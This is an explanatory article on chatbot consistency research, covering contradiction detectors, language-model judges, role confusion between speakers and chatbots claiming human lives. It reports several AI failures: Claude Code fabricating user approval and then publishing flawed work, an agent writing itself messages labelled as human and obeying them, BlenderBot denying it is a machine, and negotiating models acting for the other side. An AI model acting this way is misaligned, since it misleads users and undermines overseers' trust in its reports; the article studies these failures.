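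The whole-dialogue detector labelled only 34.4% of these edited dialogues correctly, against 78.4% for the pairwise one. It reported a contradiction in the other two thirds, although none remained. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had learned superficial patterns in the training data. One likely source of these patterns is how the data was collected. People who were trying to contradict themselves wrote all the contradictory endings, while the other endings came from ordinary conversation, so a classifier could score well by recognising the style of the deliberate contradictions. Comparing utterances in pairs makes this harder, but the pairwise detector's errors on the edited dialogues suggest that it is still possible.

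The choice of pretrained model also affects how well a detector works on chatbot dialogue. Pairwise detectors built on RoBERTa, Electra and BART all scored between 93% and 95% on the human-written test, but 84.7%, 80.8% and 79.2% respectively on the human-bot test. Accuracy on contradictions that people were asked to write is therefore a poor guide to which detector will work best on a chatbot.

### When most replies are fine

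Half the dialogues in the tests above contain a contradiction, far more than in real conversations. In the full logs behind the human-bot test, 381 of the 8,933 bot utterances (4.3%) are contradictions. Even this rate is probably higher than normal, since Nie and colleagues told some workers to goad the bots.

On these logs, the best pairwise detector had a recall of 74.3% and a precision of 23.9%. It caught about 283 of the 381 contradictions that people had labeled, but it also flagged about 900 replies that they had not labeled as contradictions.

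The detector did not become worse at telling the two kinds of reply apart. It wrongly flagged 900 of 8,552 acceptable replies, or 10.5%. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is this false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of replies that are contradictions, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With recall $r$ = 0.743 and false-alarm rate $f$ = 0.105, precision would be 88% if half the replies were contradictions. At the actual share of 4.3%, precision falls to 24%, and for a chatbot that contradicted itself in 1% of replies it would be about 7%. The same detector therefore becomes less useful for finding a chatbot's remaining errors as the chatbot improves. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10.5% to about 3.3% for half its alarms on Nie and colleagues' logs to be correct.

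False alarms could become more likely as a conversation gets longer. The pairwise method compares each new reply with the earlier utterances and reports a contradiction if any one pair scores too high, so later replies have more chances to be wrongly flagged. If a harmless pair has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the pairs are independent, a reply with 15 earlier utterances has a 14% chance of at least one.

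A developer who wants to block contradictory replies, and can send others instead, may tolerate many false alarms. A researcher can't use the raw count of flagged replies to measure how often a bot contradicts itself, but can still use the detector's scores to compare bots. Nie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the detector's average score for a bot and how often people marked its replies as contradictions. The detector flagged 5.5% of the utterances written by people, compared with 74.3% of the bot utterances that three annotators agreed were contradictions.

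In Finch, Paek and Choi's independent study of ABC-Eval labels, the DECODE detector reached an F1 of 31.1% for self-contradictions on those 1,634 replies. It flagged 215 replies, about twice as many as a person did. These figures give a precision of about 23%, almost the same as in Nie and colleagues' logs, but a recall of only about 49%. One of the four bots used the DECODE detector to choose its replies, so that bot's remaining contradictions were ones the detector tends to miss. Nie and colleagues' contradictions may also have been clearer, since several people had verified them. Two people scored only 44.3% against each other, so the detector was closer to human performance than its F1 alone suggests.

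### What comparing pairs leaves out

The pairwise method leaves out everything the other speaker said. Suppose a user asks "Do you have any pets?" and the bot answers "Yes, two." If the bot later says that it has never owned an animal, the detector compares this with "Yes, two", which doesn't mention animals. Nie and colleagues acknowledged the problem, giving the example of a pronoun that refers to something the other speaker brought up.

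One remedy is utterance rewriting, in which a separate model rewrites each utterance so that it makes sense on its own, turning "Yes, two" into "Yes, I have two pets". *Robust Dialogue Utterance Rewriting as Sequence Tagging* (2020) gives an example from a Chinese conversation about the weather. The last message leaves out the name Shanghai and refers to the constant rain only as "this", and the rewritten version states both explicitly.

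*Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter* (2019) used utterance rewriting to help a chatbot understand its users. Jin, Liu and colleagues brought the technique to contradiction detection in *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting* (2022), and *An Unsupervised Dialogue Topic Segmentation Model Based on Utterance Rewriting* (2024) applies it to dividing conversations into topics. In contradiction detection, the classifier still compares utterances in pairs, but the rewriter first turns them into complete sentences. However, the rewriter could replace a pronoun with the wrong noun and so create a contradiction that the bot never made.

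Rewriting doesn't help when a contradiction involves more than two statements. Suppose a bot says that its daughter was born when it was thirty, that she is now twenty-five, and that it is forty-five. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't, because the first two would make the bot fifty-five. Welleck and colleagues explicitly left such cases out, and a detector that takes the highest score over pairs can't find them. The whole-dialogue method could in principle, if it learned during training to use the conversation properly.

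### Contradictions that models write

DECODE's training examples come from people who contradicted themselves on purpose. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) asked whether chatbots produce the same kinds of contradictions. To collect many contradictions, which are rare in ordinary chat, they looked for conversations likely to provoke them.

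Sato and colleagues chose follow-up questions. If one speaker says she hurt her toe doing ballet, and the other later asks whether she practises often, her answer has to agree with the first remark. To find such questions automatically, they used BlenderBot to measure how much less probable a question became when they removed the remark it seemed to refer to. They selected 4,350 conversations this way and collected responses to each from eight models, including PLATO-XL, ChatGPT and three generations of BlenderBot.

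Three people judged each answer. Sato and colleagues labelled an answer contradictory if at least two of them saw a contradiction, and consistent only if none did. They excluded the answers in which exactly one person saw a contradiction, about a fifth of the total. This left 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent answers. About 30% of all the answers were contradictory, but the questions were chosen to provoke contradictions.

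The models' contradictions differed from human-written ones in two ways. First, models sometimes contradicted themselves within a single reply. One wrote that it had been to a travel destination and really liked it, then added that the place was in a country it had never been to. For seven of the eight models, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictions were of this kind, compared with none of 200 human-written ones sampled from DECODE. A method that only compares a reply with earlier utterances isn't designed to catch them, although such replies will often conflict with an earlier utterance too.

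Second, the models' contradictions were more ambiguous. In one conversation, a speaker reports a promising interview and the other asks how it went. In the model-written reply, the first speaker thinks it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction unless it means a second interview. When one judge saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time for human-written replies and 30.4% of the time for model-written ones.

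These differences strongly affected detectors. Sato and colleagues trained one pairwise detector on DECODE and another on the same number of examples from their own collection. They tested the second only on replies from models left out of its training data.

| Test replies | Trained on DECODE | Trained on model-written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (DECODE) | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Written by the eight models | 54.0–65.5% | 69.0–80.0% |
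| Human-bot chats (Nie and colleagues) | 74.9% | 78.7% |

A detector that is right 95% of the time on human-written contradictions was therefore not much better than chance on some models' responses. Training a new detector on real model errors improved detection, even on conversations from other datasets. Human judges had disagreed on 51.3% of the contradictions that only the new detector caught, compared with 43.3% of those that both detectors caught. So part of the gain came from ambiguous cases, because the new detector had learned a broader idea of contradiction from its training labels.

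### Language models as judges

A general language model can also detect contradictions, without special training data. The developer gives it the conversation, a definition of the error and the reply to check. Early results were poor. In 2023, Finch and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 on the ABC-Eval replies and obtained an F1 of 20.7% for self-contradictions, below the DECODE detector's 31.1%. ChatGPT-3.5 cost about two cents per conversation for each behaviour, compared with 29 cents to $1.96 for human annotators.

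Because ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning, Finch and colleagues could study its mistakes. In one conversation, a bot said it had not heard of a singer, then praised the distinct sound of her latest album, and ChatGPT found no contradiction. In other cases it failed to account for what someone had said earlier, or attributed a remark to the wrong speaker. Among other remedies, the researchers suggested comparing each reply with one earlier turn at a time, much as Nie and colleagues had done. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) adds a second task: after finding a contradiction, the model has to rewrite one or both of the conflicting utterances.

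More recent models agree with people much better on related tasks when the question is clear. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) examines when a chatbot changes its position under pressure from a user. In debates, where the chatbot plainly agrees or disagrees, GPT-4o's judgements agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.92. In conversations where the positions were only implied, kappa fell to 0.63–0.69. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, gives the judge a written list of requirements for each reply. Six language models agreed with human graders at kappas of 0.77–0.87.

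Models also struggle with distinctions that people find difficult. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) defines four outcomes for a chatbot's claim after a user disputes it. The model used as a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with a human expert at a kappa of 0.52, and two people agreed with each other at 0.54. On the replies where the two people agreed, the judge gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time, but this rose to 85.2% when the only question was whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (2025) finds generally low agreement between a language model and human annotators, with the highest agreement on whether each speaker kept a consistent stance.

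These results are encouraging for contradiction detection, but the task was slightly different. In the tests of sycophancy and disputed claims, the judge was given the claim to track. In an ordinary chat, it must first find the two conflicting statements among many unrelated ones.

Recent work on personas uses language models for this harder job. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, chose a language model over a trained classifier because they expected it to notice subtler contradictions. Their judge $J$ returns 1 if two utterances are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a speaker's replies $r_1$ to $r_T$, the score is

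$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Taking a reply's lowest consistency score against earlier replies works like taking its highest contradiction score, so a single conflict reduces the reply's score to zero. If one of ten replies conflicts with an earlier one, the overall score is 8/9, or 0.89. Both methods miss contradictions that only appear when three statements are considered together.

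*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) avoids that blind spot by having the judge check each new reply against the whole conversation so far. To make contradictions more likely to surface, an automatic interviewer bases each question on what the previous answers imply, so the character has to build on its own claims over a 50-turn session. Kim and colleagues interviewed 63 real people and 80 artificial characters from eight existing systems. None of the systems matched the people on a combined score for staying consistent with earlier answers, with facts about the world, and when asked the same questions again.

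A character could avoid contradicting itself by refusing to answer. Kim and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the share of replies free of contradiction and the share of questions that received a real answer. A character that never contradicts itself but answers only one question in five scores 0.33.

Kim and colleagues also define contradiction more narrowly than Welleck and colleagues do. They leave out preferences, values and personality, because real people often combine traits that seem to conflict, such as being outgoing and preferring to stay at home. Welleck and colleagues would count it as a contradiction if a speaker looked forward to a basketball game and also disliked attending sporting events, but that pair would not lower the score under Kim and colleagues' rules.

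## Taking over the other speaker's identity

A chatbot's statements can be consistent with one another and still describe its partner instead of itself. Shuster and colleagues give an example set in a castle kitchen, where their model played a helper and its partner played a hunter chopping meat to sell. The starving helper asked for a piece, and the hunter wanted three cents a pound. The model answered that it had no money and added, "I'm just a poor hunter trying to make a living."

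Milder cases are easy to overlook in a single chat. BlenderBot, for example, tended to claim the same pets as the user and to like the same bands. According to Shuster and colleagues, a bot whose partner is a software engineer is likely to say that it is one too, and it may retell its partner's trip to a conference as its own. A consistent character would either own a dog or not, whoever it was talking to, but a copying bot claims to own a dog when it talks to dog owners and a cat when it talks to cat owners.

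Forum threads probably contribute to the problem because their speakers keep changing. Shuster and colleagues connect it with the general tendency of language models to repeat themselves and to be too little influenced by word order. A model that picks up "hunter", "helper" and "starving" without tracking which word belongs to which speaker could easily produce the poor hunter's line.

### BlenderBot in a fantasy game

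These errors are easier to count when the character's identity is fixed in advance. Shuster and colleagues used LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game with hundreds of characters and places, for which people had already role-played about 8,500 conversations. They fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on these conversations, giving it as input the names of both characters, descriptions of its own character and the location, and the conversation so far.

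Crowdworkers then held 100 conversations with each version of the model. They marked every reply that was repetitive or off-topic, or that contained a contradiction, a mistaken identity or a mistaken location. At the end they rated how engaging the model was, from 1 to 5. The basic BlenderBot model mistook its identity in 6.45% of its replies, and 35.1% of its conversations contained at least one such error. The figures for people were 1.34% and 5%. A model that chose its replies from lines people had written did about as badly as BlenderBot (6.14% and 34.7%), so the fault doesn't come only from composing new sentences.

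The errors included misidentifying the partner as well as making false claims about oneself. In a small sample from the basic model, 58% of the errors involved treating the partner as the character the model itself was playing, as if the helper had greeted the hunter as "helper".

BlenderBot's 128-token input seemed a likely cause, since the character description dropped out of it as the chat went on. The researchers extended it to 1,024 tokens, enough for the full description and conversation in every example, but this did not help. With the longer input, the model mistook its identity in 7.35% of replies and 38.4% of conversations. The researchers concluded that the problem had got worse, but the percentages imply about 58 errors in 789 replies with the longer input and 50 in 775 with the shorter one, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

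At the point of the mistake in the poor hunter's line, the model gave "hunter" a probability of 0.39 and "helper" only 0.12, so this wasn't an unlikely word sampled by bad luck from a long list of options either.

### A classifier that guesses who is speaking

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Shuster and colleagues also built an automatic measure, role-playing accuracy. They trained a classifier to read the description of the scene, some earlier turns and a reply, and then to pick the speaker from a list of 427 characters. If $c^*$ is the character that the model should be playing and $\hat{c}(r_i)$ is the classifier's guess for reply $r_i$, then over $N$ replies

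$$\text{role-playing accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{c}(r_i) = c^*\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

Speakers in a two-person chat take turns, so a classifier could identify the speaker just by counting turns. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on replies from any later point in the conversation, not only the next turn. The classifier identified the right character 89.3% of the time when given the scene and all the earlier turns, 77.6% with the scene but no earlier turns, and 10.4% with only the reply. Random guessing would score about 0.2%.

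They trained another version of the classifier on unfinished sentences, cut off after each token, so that it could classify a reply while the dialogue model was still writing it. This version correctly classified 80.5% of partial replies and 84.3% of complete ones. In one test, a sea witch says to a mermaid, "Hey there Mermaid! Long time, no see." After "Hey there", the classifier gives a 55% probability that the sea witch is speaking. After "Mermaid!", the probability rises to 99.8%. When the researchers changed the name in the greeting to "Sea Witch", the prediction switched to the mermaid as soon as the classifier reached "sea".

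The measure has limits, since it classified only 92.8% of human-written lines as in character. Some lines suit either speaker, especially at the start of a conversation, when a horse and its enemy could both ask "What brings you here?" A priest and a priestess may talk alike throughout. Some crowdworkers play their parts badly. The classifier also makes mistakes, such as attributing "Why hello there, your majesty!" to the king instead of his gardener.

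Annotators found mistaken identity in only 1.34% of human lines, so most of the classifier's flags on those lines are probably false alarms. The classifier is better at comparing models. On the test conversations, it scored people 5.1 percentage points above the basic model, the same gap that the human annotators found. Across all the models in the study, the correlation between role-playing accuracy and the rate of mistaken identity was −0.76.

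### Five remedies

The simplest remedy was to re-rank complete replies. Beam search produced ten candidates, and the classifier picked the one most likely to come from the right character.

Re-ranking finished candidates fails if all ten make the same mistake, which can easily happen because beam search tends to produce near-copies. PACER (Partial And Complete Efficient Re-ranking) addresses this by also re-ranking during generation. At some positions in the reply, the word-by-word classifier rescores the ten most probable next tokens according to which character they suggest. PACER then re-ranks the finished candidates as before. Rescoring tokens at every position made generation 11.5 times slower, but with rescoring at 5% of positions, the whole process took only 1.2 times as long as normal.

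The researchers tried two other remedies, both of which changed the training. They used an unlikelihood loss to penalise tokens at which the classifier detected the wrong character. They also used a joint objective to train the model to identify the speaker as well as write replies, adding two layers on top of the network that used its internal state to name the character.

The last remedy changed how the model uses its input. Each layer of the decoder, the part of the network that writes the reply, normally attends to the words written so far and then to the whole input. Shuster and colleagues added a further step, in which the decoder attends again to a short extract containing the character's name and description, the partner's name and, in some versions, the setting. This step reuses existing parameters, so the model doesn't get larger.

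| Version | Input limit (tokens) | Role-playing accuracy | Mistaken identity, replies | Mistaken identity, conversations | Engagingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.7% | 1.34% | 5% | – |
| Basic model | 128 | 87.6% | 6.45% | 35.1% | 4.04 |
| Basic model | 1,024 | 87.7% | 7.35% | 38.4% | 4.16 |
| Re-ranking complete replies | 128 | 92.1% | 5.56% | 34.7% | 4.14 |
| PACER | 128 | 92.8% | 4.27% | 33.7% | 3.96 |
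| Unlikelihood, worst token only | 128 | 87.5% | 7.13% | 39.4% | 3.87 |
| Unlikelihood, all wrong tokens | 128 | 88.1% | 10.51% | 43.0% | 3.87 |
| Joint speaker identification | 1,024 | 87.7% | 10.00% | 49.0% | 4.21 |
| Attending again to the character | 128 | 91.7% | 4.82% | 28.4% | 4.18 |
| Attending again to the character | 1,024 | 92.2% | 4.00% | 23.8% | 4.34 |
| Attending again, plus PACER | 128 | 95.3% | 4.07% | 24.5% | 4.32 |
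| Attending again, plus re-ranking | 128 | 95.2% | 2.23% | 14.7% | 4.24 |

Re-ranking alone hardly changed the share of conversations with a mistaken-identity error on the short-input model. On the model with the longer input, it reduced these errors to 4.81% of replies and 24.5% of conversations. PACER beat ordinary re-ranking on the short-input model, but with the longer input it left errors in 7.13% of replies, about the same rate as with no remedy.

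Unlikelihood training didn't help, and the version that penalised every wrong token made the problem worse. The researchers suspected that discouraging one out-of-character word left too many others that would lead to the same mistake.

### Identifying the speaker without speaking in character

The model trained with the joint objective picked the right speaker out of 427 characters 87.4% of the time, yet it mistook its own identity in almost half of its conversations, more than any other version. Much of the information needed to name the speaker seems to have been in the network from the start, because one version named the right character 70.9% of the time when the researchers trained only the added layers.

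A likely reason is that identifying a speaker and talking like one are different tasks. In training, the added layers process a reply that a person has already written, where clues such as "your majesty" can show who wrote it. When the model generates a reply, it has no finished text to examine and picks each word by how likely it is to come next. The joint objective does nothing to make the partner's words less likely. Shuster and colleagues left open how to train a model to use its ability to identify speakers to produce better replies.

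Attending again to the character description may have worked because it acts directly on the choice of words. The long-input model's role-playing accuracy on the validation set rose from 88.4% to 91.8% when it attended again to only the description, names and setting, and to 92.6% with a second pass. A third pass lost some of the gain. Accuracy did not improve when the model attended again to everything, including the conversation.

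The researchers also tried building the extract from the parts of the input that the model already attended to most, but this did not help. In one example they plotted, the basic model attended very little to the characters' names, so an extract selected this way would probably have left out the information the model most needed.

Adding ordinary re-ranking gave the best result, with mistaken identity in 2.23% of replies and 14.7% of conversations. That is about 18 errors in 806 replies, compared with 50 in 775 for the basic model, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. The conversation rate is still nearly three times that of people.

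The same model scores higher than people on role-playing accuracy, at 95.2% against 92.7%, but this score is biased because the classifier that chose the replies also marked them. When the researchers generated candidates by random sampling instead of beam search, which gave the classifier a more varied set, role-playing accuracy reached 97.1% on the validation set. But crowdworkers found mistaken identity in 8.68% of that version's replies, more than for the basic model. Some of its replies did not address any character in the conversation, so the classifier was apparently giving high scores for something other than staying in role.

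### Role confusion in Chinese chatbots

Chatbots trained on Chinese social media made similar mistakes. *CDConv* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 conversations with two of them, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and roughly one contradiction each, and 18% of the contradictions were what the researchers call role confusion.

Their definition is narrower than Shuster and colleagues'. A reply shows role confusion if it makes more sense as the user's answer to the bot's last message than as the bot's answer to the user. In one example, a user asks what grade the bot is in. The bot says it is in the third year of junior high and asks, "and you?" The user replies only "Emm". The bot then answers its own question on the user's behalf, saying that it is older and in the third year of senior high. The poor hunter's line would not count under this definition, because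 it responds to what his partner said.

Short, empty replies like "Emm" triggered role confusion most reliably. When Zheng and colleagues followed a bot's message with one of 145 such replies, PLATO confused the roles 27% of the time and EVA 14%. With their other kinds of prompt, such as rephrasing an earlier question, the rates were 3–12% for PLATO and at most 6% for EVA. After a nearly empty reply, the last substantial message in the conversation is the bot's own question. A test in which users write full, cooperative messages would miss much of this confusion.

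Role confusion was also hard to detect. The best classifier Zheng and colleagues trained reached an F1 of only 49.5% for it, compared with 71.0% for contradictions of earlier statements. Giving a classifier the whole conversation made it worse at spotting role confusion than giving it just the bot's two utterances. Their best method used the bot's earlier message, the user's reply and the bot's answer.

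### When two language models talk to each other

Current assistants have a stable default character, but developers often ask them to play someone else. A model may act as a customer to test a shopping assistant, or negotiate for a real buyer with a model that represents the seller. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of models, most of them about hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies, and found that models often took over their partner's role, especially when playing the customer.

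When a hotel's agent quoted a price, the model assigned to book a room answered "I've saved that offer for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, acting as a buyer of batteries, told the supplier "we can meet your requirements" and wrote a sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. A car buyer offered to include a backup camera and named a total price, and the dealer's agent accepted as if nothing were wrong.

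The rates varied greatly among these models, which were current in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took over its partner's role in 64–73% of completed conversations, depending on what was for sale, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 2–10%. Size and reasoning don't explain the differences. Two Llama 3.1 models, one small and one medium-sized, took over the role in only about 10% of conversations. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning made no difference.

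These figures can't be compared with BlenderBot's 35.1% to measure progress. The task was different, and the judge, GPT-4o, counted any message that would have suited the partner better, even if the model made no false claim about who it was. The measured rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o found the problem in 28% of the conversations in one sample, while three other language models found it in 38–46% of them.

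An instruction to represent only the customer's interests did not solve the problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60% with every version of the prompt. When Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to begin with a short statement of the model's role, the rate fell to 9%, but they tested this only on GPT and Claude models, not on the Gemini models with the highest rates. Like the extra attention step in BlenderBot, this format puts the character's identity next to the words the model is about to write.

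### Which lines are mine?

Labelling is also a problem when two models talk to each other. Developers train chat models on transcripts that mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's. If both models receive the same transcript with the same labels, the labels can be right for only one of them, and the other model's earlier turns appear under its partner's label.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, tested a simple fix. They store each turn as a speaker $s_k$ and a text $c_k$, and relabel the history for whichever model is about to speak. Model $i$ receives the pairs $(\phi_i(s_k), c_k)$, where

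$$\phi_i(s) = \begin{cases} \text{self} & \text{if } s = i \\ \text{partner} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The words and their order stay the same. Bao and colleagues used a similar idea when training PLATO-XL, but here the model needs no new training.

In these conversations, one model played a client with a problem and the other a listener. With ordinary labels, clients often became advisers. One client, who had asked for help with confusing investments, suggested in its next turn that its partner start with a budget, and later said "I'm here for you." Human annotators found such a reversal in 9–82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, with the highest rate when GPT-4o-mini talked to itself. After relabelling, they found no reversals in any of the nine pairings.

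This is strong evidence that unclear labels cause much of the problem in such simulations, but it comes from three models in fairly short conversations. A language model acting as judge also still flagged 3–24% of the relabelled conversations. The human annotators rejected those verdicts, although they agreed with the judge on 86% of conversations with ordinary labels.

Luo and Laban suggest two further causes. One is feedback, in which one model's slip becomes part of the other's input and prompts a similar slip. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that models in 20-turn debates influenced each other's style, but unequally. Other models moved towards Claude Haiku's style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This resembles copying a partner's tastes more than taking over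 a partner's identity.

The other suggested cause is assistant training. A model that has learned to be helpful may revert to helping when it should be asking for help. In a conversation with an adviser or a hotel clerk, this looks the same as taking over the partner's role.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this pull inside a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on each of 720 dialogues from the user's point of view and then from the assistant's, and averaged the differences in its internal activity:

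$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(h(d, \text{user}) - h(d, \text{assistant})\right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of dialogues and $h$ is the activity in one layer as the reflection begins. The resulting direction $v$ tracks how much the model is behaving like a user. When the model played a user in 100 longer conversations, its activity along $v$ weakened as the conversations went on.

Pushing the activity back along $v$ made the model write more like a real user, but it also exaggerated how users behave. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages to a maths tutor. The model playing a student did so in 39.4% without the push and 57.2% with the strongest one. Strong pushes also blurred the individual profiles the researchers had given the simulated students, so the direction seems to represent users in general and not any particular person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes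 the more direct approach of training a separate model on the user's side of real conversations.

### Crediting the user with the model's own words

A model can also make the opposite mistake and attribute its own words to the user. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's programming agent to find the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the errors. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

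Young reports a similar fault in Claude Code when it was monitoring training runs on its own. Between checks, it wrote itself messages labelled as coming from a human. Some contained instructions to monitor differently, which it followed.

The cause is in dispute. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, at first blamed the software around the model, which might be passing the model's private reasoning back to it under the user's label. Readers then reported similar behaviour from other models and interfaces, often when a conversation was near the model's length limit. Both explanations are plausible. A language model learns from transcripts containing both sides of a conversation, so it can write the user's next message as well as its own. If the software then labels that message as the user's, the model cannot easily tell that the user never sent it.

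## Claims to a human life that a machine cannot have had

A chatbot can keep track of who said what, give the same answers every time, and still describe a life it could not have lived. When a user asks about its day, it might say it sat in traffic on the way to pick up its daughter from school. If its later replies are consistent with having a daughter, it will pass a test for contradictions.

Nearly every forum comment comes from a person with a body, a home town and relatives, so a model that imitates forum answers will almost always describe a human life. Even negative answers usually imply one. Someone without children might reply "not yet", which is as untrue of a chatbot as "yes, two boys". Roller and colleagues also removed comments by known bots from BlenderBot's training data, which made machine authors even rarer. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, point out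 that human conversations are unlikely to contain replies in which the speaker says it is not human.

Preventing contradictions only makes the model keep to one invented human life. If a chatbot has mentioned a daughter and then says that it is a program and has no children, a contradiction detector is designed to flag the second statement, even though it is true.

### How much of the training data a machine could truthfully say

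Robots-Dont-Cry (Gros et al., 2022) measured how common these claims are. The study took about 100 two-turn exchanges from each of nine sources, and 880 of these exchanges had enough ratings to use. People wrote the replies in seven of the sources, and BlenderBot and its successor wrote the rest. Crowdworkers read the first turn as their own message and the second as the reply of a machine called R. The survey described R to some workers as a friendly humanoid robot and to others as a chatbot on a phone or smart speaker.

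The crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully give each reply, and separately whether they would be comfortable with it. The answers can differ. For example, a machine can smoke, as a Westinghouse robot did at the 1939 World's Fair, but people may not want one that does. A reply counted as possible if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3. A reply rated 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 would count as impossible because its mean is 2.4, even though its median is 3.

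| Source | Kind of text | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |
| Empathetic Dialogues | Replies by the listener | About 10% |
| Persuasion for Good | Appeals to give to charity | About 10% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Chats based on an encyclopedia article | About 14% |
| Reddit | Comments from 100 busy communities | About 20% |
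| Multi-Session Chat | Strangers getting to know each other | About 30% |
| BlenderBot | Replies to people | About a third |
| BlenderBot 2 | Replies to R-U-A-Robot messages | About a third |
| PersonaChat | Single persona sentences | About half |

BlenderBot's rate was higher than Reddit's, possibly because its fine-tuning included chats between people playing characters from PersonaChat. The subject of conversation may also have contributed, since people getting acquainted ask about families and jobs more often than commenters on a news story do. But with about 100 replies per source, a gap of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

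These rates add up quickly over a conversation. If a third of a chatbot's replies contain a claim that is impossible for a machine, and the replies are independent, seven replies have a 94% chance of including at least one such claim. Even at 10% per reply, the chance is 52%. PersonaChat characters have three to five sentences each. If half the sentences are impossible, and again independent, a machine could truthfully adopt only 3–13% of the characters in full.

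The percentages are rough because each question received only 4.3 ratings on average, and just 47% of the survey responses passed the checks for attention and effort. Gros and colleagues read 215 explanations for low ratings that remained after this filtering and found 80 unclear. All the crowdworkers gave their location as the United States, and 68% were aged 30 to 49, about twice that group's share of American adults. They judged isolated pairs of lines rather than taking part in a conversation. The difference between booking dialogues and persona sentences is too large for these problems to explain, but the order of the sources in between is less certain.

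Some of the judgements also depend on what people think machines are like. Among the explanations that made sense, the most common was that a machine can't have feelings or preferences. People can reasonably disagree about a chatbot that says it loves jazz, whereas one that claims to have a sister is wrong on any view. The form of the machine mattered less than the researchers had expected. Excluding the booking dialogues, replies scored 3.62 on average for the humanoid robot and 3.48 for the chatbot.

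Gros and colleagues also tried to detect impossible replies automatically. In a test, one of their best classifiers caught 84% of them, but only 41% of the replies it flagged were impossible. They also gave GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, a prompt that described it as an AI assistant, but about 17% of the largest version's replies to user messages chosen to be difficult were still impossible. They found no clear difference between models with about 1 billion and 175 billion parameters.

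### When the user asks

Some users ask outright whether they are talking to a machine. For R-U-A-Robot, Gros and colleagues collected 2,720 ways of asking this, 3,400 messages that need some other answer, such as "do you like robots?", and 680 ambiguous messages. Developers can use the collection to train a classifier that recognises the question and triggers a truthful scripted reply. The best classifier correctly labelled 95.5% of the test messages and 89.5% in a harder test with messages from other crowdworkers. It missed some unusual phrasings, including "r u an machine".

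The researchers put "are you a mother?" among the questions that need some other answer, because confirming that the speaker is a machine would not be enough. A chatbot with this safeguard could therefore admit to being a machine when asked directly and still claim to have children.

They then asked the 1.4-billion-parameter BlenderBot whether it was a machine, using 100 different phrasings, each at the start of a new conversation. It denied being a machine 70 times and confirmed it 8 times. They suggest that it learned this from people who denied being robots.

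When the researchers gave the model persona sentences that identified it as a chatbot, it confirmed that it was one in 43 replies, denied it in 28, and did both in another 25. One of those 25 began "Yes, I am human" and went on to say that the model was a chatbot that knew it wasn't a real person. The persona was true of the model, but the model contradicted itself when it followed the persona only partly. The test was also easy, because the question came immediately after the persona. The researchers expected the model to mention its persona less often later in a conversation.

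Of two commercial voice assistants, Google Assistant confirmed that it was a machine for 35 of the phrasings and Amazon's Alexa for 15. For the rest, they usually failed to handle the question rather than claiming to be human. The test gave rare phrasings the same weight as common ones, so these counts don't show how often real users got a poor answer.

A truthful reply does not have to put users off. In a survey, 96 people rated answers from a chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7. "I am a chatbot" scored 6.3 for appropriateness and 5.8 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.9 and 2.3 for "I am human". The truthful answer scored 4.7 for friendliness, which rose to 5.5 when the chatbot added that it was designed to help people get things done. But the survey labelled the speaker as a chatbot, so respondents already knew it was not human. Someone absorbed in a conversation with a character might react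 differently.

### The argument over human personas

Developers have had practical reasons to give chatbots human characters. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that when a chatbot talks about itself, it encourages users to talk about themselves, even if its claims are obviously insincere. Human-like design can also increase engagement and satisfaction, and researchers often score chatbots on how human they seem. A persona may also help a model stay consistent by giving it one set of facts to keep to.

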